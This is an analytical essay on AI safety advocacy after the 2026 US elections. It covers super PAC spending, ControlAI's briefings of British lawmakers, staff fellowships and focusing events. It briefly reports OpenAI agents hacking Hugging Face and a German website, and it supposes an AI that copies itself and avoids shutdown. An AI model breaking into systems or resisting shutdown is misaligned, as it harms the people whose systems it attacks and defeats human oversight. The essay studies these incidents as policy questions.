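Democratic candidates ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate pause on new data centers and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. An advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

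Most of this campaigning was about electricity, jobs and tax breaks. A politician who won by opposing a data center has a reason to restrict construction, but much less reason to spend months on rules for testing advanced AI systems. AI safety groups may therefore have gained many allies on data centers but far fewer champions on the dangers that concern them most.

Public First did little to give its candidates a clearer mandate. Curi reports that its advertisements, like Leading the Future's, largely avoided the subject of AI. This may have been a sensible way to win votes when few people ranked AI as their top issue, but officials who won this way have no evidence that voters chose them for their views on AI. The newer groups emphasized AI, and officials could have learned more from their races about voters' views on it if the national swing had been smaller.

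### Did politicians become less afraid?

A super PAC can influence politicians it never spends money on. After crypto groups spent heavily in 2024, AI safety donors feared that Leading the Future would do the same, and that members of Congress would avoid the subject of AI to protect themselves. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi that he wanted to prevent this silence.

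This gives the $19 million spent on Bores another possible purpose. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that each side was partly sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning that it would attack any who regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to defend them. If that promise made each of 300 cautious members of Congress 2 percentage points more likely to support an AI bill, it would add six votes on average, which is worth far more than one seat.

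Some signs suggest that the threat weakened. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. It also supported Representative Nathaniel Moran with $200,000 even though he had cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so it was evidently not punishing everyone who favored regulation. Lasher endorsed strong federal rules a few months after seeing the network spend $8 million against Bores. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts that members of Congress will fear the industry's super PACs less after the election.

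Safety groups deserve only part of the credit for this. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because OpenAI staff objected. Hashim and Irwin also point to recent incidents in which AI systems went rogue, and to voters' strong support for regulation. Supporting a popular policy is less risky for politicians, even without a super PAC's promise of help.

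The New York result could also discourage ambitious state legislators from writing AI laws. Bores wrote one, attracted $8 million in attacks and lost, even with more than twice as much money on his side. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will continue through 2028.

Guardrails Alliance is trying to create the opposite fear by making politicians see the AI industry's money as a liability. Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests how an opponent can use such money, or a record of supporting data centers, against a candidate. Some Democrats object that the group's attacks on fellow Democrats could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

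Sponsorship of AI bills in the next Congress offers a way to test whether fear of a hostile super PAC had been holding members back. Members in close seats had the most to lose from such a group, so if the threat has weakened, their sponsorship should rise more than that of members in safe seats. If sponsorship rises equally in both groups, public opinion and events are the more likely causes.

### What the winners can do from January 2027

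The election helped supporters of AI regulation most by giving Democrats control of committees. From January, Democrats will choose the chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and which bills to consider. The chairs can also subpoena company documents and require executives to testify. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said before the election that Democrats would call the heads of AI companies before Congress. The new Senate majority can also block the president's nominees.

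Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Hashim wrote on the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to pass an AI bill. If President Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him.

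Hashim still expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems. He argues that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after such a heavy defeat, and that Trump might sign a bill he would once have rejected. Hashim made this informed guess within hours of the results, and it depends heavily on Trump, who is unpredictable.

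Public First's losses matter more because its bills need Republican votes. The group tried to build support in both parties, but four of its five named Republican candidates lost. Ricketts won, but accepting the group's help doesn't commit him to voting for its bills. If AI safety becomes a mainly Democratic cause, its supporters may struggle to win Republican votes, and Democratic leaders may learn that they can take those supporters for granted.

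New members will have limited power over AI legislation. Pho (2026) notes in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that Wiener's party is ready to regulate AI, but he arrives as a freshman. He won't chair a committee, but he can draft bills, help senior members with theirs and recruit cosponsors. Rutinel, who sponsored an early AI law in Colorado, could do the same.

Abdul El-Sayed, whom Guardrails Alliance supported, won Michigan's Senate race after calling for a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligent AI. A senator has more power than a House member to delay business and demand changes. But El-Sayed has so far only made campaign promises on AI, while Wiener and Rutinel have worked on legislation. Which of the three becomes a champion in Congress will be clear from their first bills and the time they spend finding votes for them.

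## Have briefings and staff placements won lawmakers to AI safety?

Late in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, two researchers and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators, nearly all of them, to find out what gets politicians' attention on a technical subject (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*).

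They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some told a story, such as how police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones.

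Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. According to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), they had registered the study's design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterward. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and expert information did about as well. The increase is relative, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 13% of the story group would have. Social and ethical messages worked as well as economic ones in both parties.

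The experiment shows that advocates can, at little expense, get some lawmakers to look at an unfamiliar issue, especially in states that have not yet passed a law on it. But lawmakers who engage with an issue do not necessarily support what the advocates want. A legislator who opens a fact sheet on facial recognition may go on to restrict the technology, buy it for the state police or forget about it.

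### How ControlAI wins signatures

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them. Its staff email members they have never met, keep writing until they get an answer, and end each meeting by asking which colleague to see next.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the 45-minute briefings. García Martínez found that more than 80% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. If she told them that AI could cause human extinction, they would want her, a stranger, to prove it. So she starts by showing them a 2023 statement, signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies, that reducing this risk should be a global priority. She then explains why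 engineers don't fully understand the systems they train, and asks why AI developers should not have to prove in advance that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. She also brings polls and press articles, which members often ask to keep.

At the end, she asks the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's own statement. Signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement also cites the experts' warning about extinction. Parliamentary staff and MPs told her at first that nobody would sign a statement that used that word.

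The statement ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign is milder than it looks. Its sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, and the promise of regulation was in Labour's election manifesto. A Labour member can sign out of loyalty to the manifesto, and a Conservative can sign to embarrass the government for not carrying it out. Both gain something without sharing ControlAI's fears, which fits the political mediation model.

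By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the rate at 48.5% a year later, counting only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. The campaign is newer abroad.

| Country | Date | Staff working on it | Briefings | Public supporters |
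|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | May 2026 | About 3 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |
| Canada | November 2026 | 1 lead | More than 135 lawmakers | More than 40 |
| United States | Spring 2026 | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices | Not given |

The Canadian figures come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* by Ishual (2026), who runs ControlAI's work in Canada. The other figures come from lgonza. Of the 125 British supporters, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The rest sit in the devolved legislatures.

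Meetings can't account for all of these signatures. Even if each of the 160 meetings was with a different parliamentarian who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would yield about 78 signatures. That leaves about 47 parliamentarians who signed without a meeting or before it began. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Introductions by colleagues probably explain many of the others. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that after the first 40 or 50 members had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, who found it less risky to join a group they trusted.

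She also found that a lawmaker's party mattered less to the conversation than a background in computing, an interest in environmental problems or a child who worked in technology. Karol and Thurston saw something similar in California's first vote on abortion, when religion divided legislators more than party did. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) describe early AI policymaking in the US states as apparently bipartisan, but identify four triggers that could turn it into a party issue.

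### From signatures to bills

Members' actions after signing are better evidence of commitment than their signatures. On January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate in the Lords on keeping advanced AI under control. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, then urged the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

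ControlAI counts this debate among its results, but Fairfax had cared about the subject for decades. He said he had first raised it as a peer in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and had spoken about it again two years before the debate. ControlAI probably helped him give a better speech and make more specific requests, which is different from converting him. Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists mostly give this kind of help.

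Other supporters have their own reasons for joining, so they could back the same statement and still disagree about a law. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Baroness Kidron among its backers, but in Fairfax's debate she spoke mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. She said AI would escape control because people had built systems for which nobody was responsible, not because it "suddenly becomes clever." Baroness Berger asked ministers in February when they expected superintelligence to arrive (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and by July she was leading the campaign in Parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports her saying that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

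Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, is the clearest example of an ally who became a champion. In December 2025, he published an article calling for regulation of superintelligence. In March 2026, he proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored the amendment. On September 8, he introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, set criminal penalties, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

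ControlAI advised on the amendment and drafted the bill. Its page on its British work had invited any parliamentarian to introduce a bill it had written. Without ControlAI, Sobel might have found another way to act on his concerns, but he would not have had this text. The group saved him months of legal drafting, and he could put the bill before Parliament, which lobbyists have no right to do.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is about three-quarters of the number of Westminster members who had signed the milder statement by May. The signatories included Arlene Foster and Zac Goldsmith, who had already spoken in Fairfax's debate, and John McDonnell, who had cosponsored Sobel's amendment.

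*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support the ban but was "exploring" narrower action on security risks. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for November 13, but bills from individual members very rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

ControlAI has won many allies who lack the power to pass its bill. Ministers decide what the government will support, and they hear mostly from the industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the technology between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Backbenchers have little power over the outcome, though they can raise an issue and embarrass a government into responding, and some will later become ministers.

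### How many would have acted anyway?

ControlAI's campaign caused all 125 signatures in the trivial sense that ControlAI wrote the statement. It is harder to say how many of the signatories would otherwise have ignored the danger, and how many would have taken it up through some other route.

The 48.5% rate can't show whether the briefings won lawmakers over, because there is no comparison group. Camp and colleagues needed a control group to find that the veteran's briefings had no measurable effect. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI are also probably more curious about it than those who never reply.

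Still, most of these members probably would not have taken a public position on superintelligence on their own. Most knew little about AI before the briefing. According to lgonza, when the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about AI and extinction. The null results in Camp and colleagues' experiments came from bills on more familiar subjects, such as veterans' benefits, about which legislators may have had less to learn.

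But ControlAI was not the only source of concern. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in 2025 that AI systems might evade human control, and a cabinet minister had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez herself credits the spread of deepfakes and the speed of AI progress with making members more receptive. In the United States, House members of both parties aired their fears about AI at a meeting in April 2026 (Rep. Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026), though ControlAI had briefed only a small share of Congress. Some British members would probably have become worried without ControlAI's briefings too.

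lgonza tries to fill the gap by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, or 45 a year. ControlAI won 125 in 16 months, a rate of about 94 a year. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after 16 months. The People's Pledge had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for such an unfamiliar issue. But a campaign can collect names quickly from people who already agreed with it, so speed doesn't measure how many minds it changed.

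ControlAI plans to open in every G7 country and could use that expansion to test whether its briefings win lawmakers over. Suppose it chose 200 members of a parliament, invited a random 100 to briefings immediately, and invited the rest six months later. Suppose also that 40 of the first 100 accepted, and that by the end of the six months 20 of the first 100 had spoken publicly about superintelligence, compared with 12 of the other 100. The early invitations would then have produced about eight extra speakers, or one for every five members briefed.

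ControlAI would have to compare everyone it invited, not only the 40 who accepted, with everyone it made wait. This comparison might underestimate the briefings' effect, because members who had been briefed could persuade colleagues who were still waiting. With only 100 members in each group, a difference of eight speakers could be due to chance, so ControlAI would need to combine results from several parliaments.

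### Lawmakers with a head start

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote AI safety bills in California and New York, had unusual reasons to notice the issue. Wiener represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, so many of the people building advanced AI were his constituents. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry before joining the state assembly, so he could judge technical arguments that most legislators have to take on trust.

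Advocates helped Wiener too. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was an official sponsor of his 2024 bill, which in California means it helped develop and promote the legislation. The sponsorship shows that he worked with the movement on the bill, but not whether the movement first interested him in AI. If his district did, the advocates found a lawmaker who was already willing and made him more effective.

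Sobel's record is similarly inconclusive. His work on the issue grew from an article to an amendment to a bill within nine months, and ControlAI helped with at least the amendment and the bill. But these dates show only that his effort increased, and other people's warnings about AI were also growing louder during those months.

Advocates can look for legislators who already have a technical background or represent many AI workers. A briefing should achieve more with these members, who may be able to write a bill as well as sign a statement. Where there are none, advocates can try to place someone with technical expertise on a legislator's staff.

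### Placing AI experts on staff

In the United States, fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress recruit people with technical knowledge, teach them how government works and help them find a temporary position in a congressional office or federal agency. The fellowship often pays the fellow, so the office gets an expert for little or nothing. Fellows can prepare questions for hearings, explain research to colleagues and help draft bills. Some stay in government when the fellowship ends.

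Expert advisers don't have to come from a movement. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) says she spent nearly twenty years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration. A movement that funds a fellowship may hope for institutional activists but get conscientious technical staff who reach their own conclusions. Such staff could still help the movement if the main obstacle is that lawmakers don't understand the problem.

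The evidence that such placements change policy is indirect. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more with the emails, which suggests that capacity helps lawmakers take up a new issue. Zelizer's experiment with a legislature's own staff member suggests that lawmakers may listen to staff who work alongside them. Neither experiment involved AI fellows. Counting AI bills from offices with fellows would also be misleading, because an office that asks for an AI expert probably already cares about AI.

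A fairer test would compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one. If 30 offices apply for 15 fellows and the program matches them partly by lot, researchers could count the AI bills, hearings and amendments each group produces over the next two years. They should also examine the content of that work, because a fellow who persuades an office to drop an unworkable clause may do more good than one who helps it produce another bill.

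Critics object that fellowships give wealthy funders hidden influence over the government. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was financing Horizon, whose fellows worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers toward hypothetical catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also worried about rules that would favor large AI companies linked to the same network.

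Defenders of the fellowships reply that the host office chooses the fellow, assigns the work and can ignore the advice. They add that lawmakers who lack expert staff will depend on the industry. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

This is a good answer to the charge that a funder dictates what fellows say, but a funder can have influence without dictating anything. If a foundation pays for AI experts and nobody pays for housing experts, an office will spend more time on AI even if its fellow is neutral. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts this. Whether the extra attention is harmful depends on whether lawmakers were neglecting AI before.

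The secrecy is easier to fix. Lord Fairfax told the House of Lords at the start of his speech who had helped him with it, so his listeners could take that into account. Congressional offices could likewise publish each fellow's name, who pays the fellow, and which bills the fellow worked on. Fellowship programs could make this a condition of placement. Publishing this information would also give researchers the records they need to find out whether placements work.

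## Can advocates create a focusing event, or only prepare for one?

Briefings and fellowships reach officials one office at a time, while an accident or a leaked document can have hundreds of officials asking about the same subject within a week. Goodwin and Jasper listed accidents and scandals among the things movements can rarely affect. Focusing events that begin with an accident are largely a matter of luck, but those that begin with a disclosure happen only if somebody runs the test, writes the report or speaks up.

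### Problems, policies and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why officials suddenly take up some subjects after ignoring them for years. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transportation. He concluded that three processes run side by side, each largely independent of the others:

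- **Problems.** Officials learn that something is wrong from statistics, complaints or a crisis.
- **Policies.** Specialists write, criticize and revise proposals, often long before any politician wants them.
- **Politics.** Elections, changes in the national mood and pressure from organized groups alter what officials are willing to do.

Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period when advocates can bring problems, policies and politics together. A crisis or an election can open one. Someone then has to attach a finished proposal to the problem and show the people in power why it suits them. The window closes when attention moves on, officials feel they have done enough, or a key supporter leaves office. It can also close because nobody has a workable proposal, so advocates who start drafting after the crisis are often too late.

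Scholars need to identify policy windows from hearings, news coverage or a change of government. Inferring them from the laws that passed would be circular, a problem that also affects the concept of political opportunity.

### Which disasters change the agenda

A disaster doesn't always create an opportunity for policy change. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared what happened in US politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In related work, he coded testimony to Congress by each speaker's affiliation and attitude. He counted only fairly rare events as focusing events, including those that mainly revealed the possibility of greater harm.

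| Event | Who was ready to use it | What the debate was mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | A cohesive group of scientists, engineers and officials | Reducing damage from the next earthquake |
| Hurricanes | No comparable group | Relief for the victims |
| Oil spills | Environmental groups, with a company to blame and visible damage | Liability and prevention |
| Nuclear accidents | Critics and defenders of nuclear power, both well organized | Whether nuclear power was safe |

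The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes best shows why organization matters. Both destroy buildings and neither is anyone's fault, but specialists had worked out how to make buildings and cities safer in earthquakes, and they used each earthquake to argue for these measures. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed paying for the damage.

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. According to the publisher's description of Birkland's book, public outrage broke a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. It could act quickly partly because members had been arguing over draft bills since the 1970s.

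The significance of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was easier to dispute. Part of the reactor's core melted but little radiation escaped, so critics could call it a near-disaster while the industry could say the safeguards had worked.

The comparison covers only four kinds of disaster in one country, and Three Mile Island was the only major US nuclear power accident. It also can't isolate the effect of organization, because the disasters differ in how often they happen, who suffers and who pays.

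### What advocates may create

No legitimate advocate may cause a harm to prove that it is possible. This rules out attacking a real hospital's computers to show that AI can do it, or keeping quiet about a dangerous flaw until somebody gets hurt. Such conduct is wrong, and it would give officials good reason to stop dealing with the movement.

Advocates may produce a disclosure by testing a model in a sealed environment, publishing a report, or helping an employee tell the public what a company knows. The danger may have existed for months, but the people who disclose it can often choose when it becomes public.

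Advocates can also influence how people interpret an event they didn't cause, as the earthquake specialists did. If an AI system breaks into a company's network, one witness may tell Congress that firms need better passwords, while another argues that developers are losing control of their systems. These two interpretations would lead Congress to write different laws.

### The deaths of young chatbot users

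In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an AI companion service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The lawsuits made the teenagers' conversations with the chatbots public.

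California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it in October. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind young users to take breaks. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a hearing in September at which Garcia and Raine's father testified. The next month, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

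Most of these politicians were already interested in technology or children's issues before the lawsuits. In September 2023, before either teenager died, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licenses for companies developing advanced AI. Katie Britt and Chris Murphy, who joined them on the chatbot bill, had already sponsored legislation to restrict children's use of social media. Padilla had introduced AI bills in 2024, though not about companions. The deaths seem to have moved existing champions onto a new subject more than they created new champions.

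Most of this work had little to do with catastrophic risk. Reminders to take a break, for example, don't stop an AI system from escaping human control. Hawley and Blumenthal worked on both subjects, and two weeks after the hearing they introduced a bill for a federal program to evaluate advanced AI systems. But their 2023 proposal shows that the deaths didn't prompt their interest in catastrophic risk.

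Allies who care about a different harm can still help. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have discouraged states for years from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had been negotiating a compromise, abandoned the compromise partly because she thought it would not protect children. If the plan had passed, it might have obstructed Scott Wiener's law on advanced AI, which California adopted that autumn.

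### Rogue agents and a resignation

By early September 2026, news organizations had reported that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On September 4, Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had broken into a German website in May. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found politicians busy with other things, and the Senate was still on summer break.

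Four days later, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action.

Coxon gave up his stake in Anthropic to speak, which is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right. His colleagues' replies confirmed that some developers share his belief, but included no test result that an outsider could check.

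The members who offered legislation most quickly already had bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence before Coxon's post. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran already had a bill requiring a "kill switch." Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their evaluation bill from the previous year. In a letter to congressional leaders, quoted by Solender in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they argued that the rogue agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger. Kingdon would expect prepared advocates to use a crisis this way.

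Some members of Congress may have been new allies. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Her earlier statements would help show whether Coxon's warning changed her mind.

It is also hard to say whether the hacks or the resignation mattered more. Congress was quiet after the hacks until Coxon spoke, but the hacks may have made his warning more believable, and lawmakers were about to return to Washington by then.

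On September 30, Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used it to present the hack as an early sign of how people could lose control of AI development. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that about a thousand agents took part in the attack and that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger.

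The legislative result was small. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no broad AI bill before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. In Kingdon's terms, advocates had a visible problem and several proposals, but the people who controlled Congress did not want to act.

### The METR report

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic on November 5, 2026, two days after the election. Anthropic had let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of this acceleration came from AI itself. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better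 AI, which then helps even more.

METR's investigation became news without anyone having to suffer a visible harm. The group had spent years building the skills and reputation that made it possible, but it also needed Anthropic's permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Advocates who depend on a company for access can disclose what they find only on terms the company accepts.

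Wiener cited the report the next day, hours after news organizations declared him the winner of his House race. He called it "very concerning" and said society needed to slow AI development, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). On December 3, he went further, asking Congress to block recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards exist, "if ever," and to cap the computing power that companies use to develop AI, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*.

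The report may have changed what Wiener asked for, but it did not make him an ally, because he had worked on catastrophic risk since 2024. His California bills concerned testing, the ability to shut systems down, and transparency, whereas a cap on computing power would directly limit how fast companies can develop AI. But he had other reasons to support such a limit. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress and warned about recursive self-improvement.

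A month after the report, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI to consider. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let a federal agency limit how quickly a company's AI capabilities grow, and they describe it as the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

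Much of this activity would probably have happened anyway. Beyer had introduced a bill on the transparency of AI models in 2023. Representative Lori Trahan was already promoting an earlier version of another of the three bills in September. Two days after METR's report, *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) described new Democratic members as already working on regulation. METR is more likely to have influenced the clause on the speed of development. Dated drafts could show whether Beyer's office added it before or after November 5, and Maloy's earlier statements could show whether the report won over a Republican.

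Unlike most of the chatbot bills, these proposals address the danger that most worries AI safety advocates. This may be because the report was about that danger, so advocates could explain the connection more easily.

### The hope for a warning shot

AI safety advocates use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident that is frightening enough to change policy but does not cause a catastrophe. Some hope that one will give officials the courage to act. History offers some support. Congress passed a large education act within a year of the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The US National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, as *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts. ChatGPT's release in 2022 was not a disaster, but it led several governments to create AI safety institutes. *When have warning shots led to international*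 adds that the release produced no binding international agreement.

Sputnik is also a reason for caution, because the United States responded by trying to go faster. Officials could respond to METR's finding the same way. A senator may read it as proof that AI is getting out of control, or that an American company has a lead it must not lose. Trump has already argued that China won't hold AI back.

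A disclosure can also lose its force when new evidence arrives. On November 20, METR published an update on AI models' abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An official who doesn't want to act can now cite these findings, even though they don't contradict the first report, which had warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade.

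Advocates make this easier if they exaggerate. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that many people took the November 5 report to mean that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement. But METR had written that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. In a companion review of Anthropic's risk report, METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. If an advocate told a senator that runaway AI had arrived, the company could refute the claim by quoting METR. After Coxon's warning, a senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

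Even sound evidence may change few minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. If evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the skeptics would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Even after that tenfold increase, a skeptic may still oppose an expensive law.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues more broadly against relying on shocks. He says that near-misses rarely make national news, and that investigators may discover AI's part in a cyberattack or an epidemic only after attention has moved on. The first shock may also concern a lesser harm, draw other groups into the debate and settle its terms before a more relevant shock occurs.

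Events so far support part of Leicht's argument. The chatbot deaths led to chatbot laws, and child safety groups influenced those laws more than people worried about extinction did. But Leicht was too pessimistic about near-misses, since the attack on Hugging Face led to a Senate hearing even though it wasn't a catastrophe. The chatbot debate also didn't use up the only chance, because Congress turned to advanced AI a year later.

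Hasty laws can also fail because, in an emergency, Congress may pass whatever it can agree on while the most important provisions take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply for 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* makes the moral objection that it is callous to hope for a disaster one is trying to prevent. The post also argues that an event warns only people who already understand enough to see what it means. A reply to the post suggests hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", which needn't involve anyone getting hurt, since an election or a careful report can also open one.

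Preparation also makes disclosures more valuable. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a window opens. If one does, a group with a finished bill and a committed sponsor has a 15% chance of getting a law passed, while a group that starts from nothing has a 3% chance. Preparation then raises the yearly chance of passing a law by 20% × (15% − 3%), or 2.4 percentage points. A disclosure that raises the chance of a window from 20% to 30% adds 1.5 points to the prepared group's yearly chance but only 0.3 to the other group's.

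For AI safety groups, preparation would mean having bills that a sponsor could introduce the same week as an incident, and experts who can explain an ambiguous incident without overstating it. Leicht recommends investing in ways to detect AI's role in a harm quickly, and building ties with unions and other groups that might become prominent after a different kind of shock. Advocates can also have a specific request ready. After the METR report, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version, which the new Democratic committee chairs could do from January.
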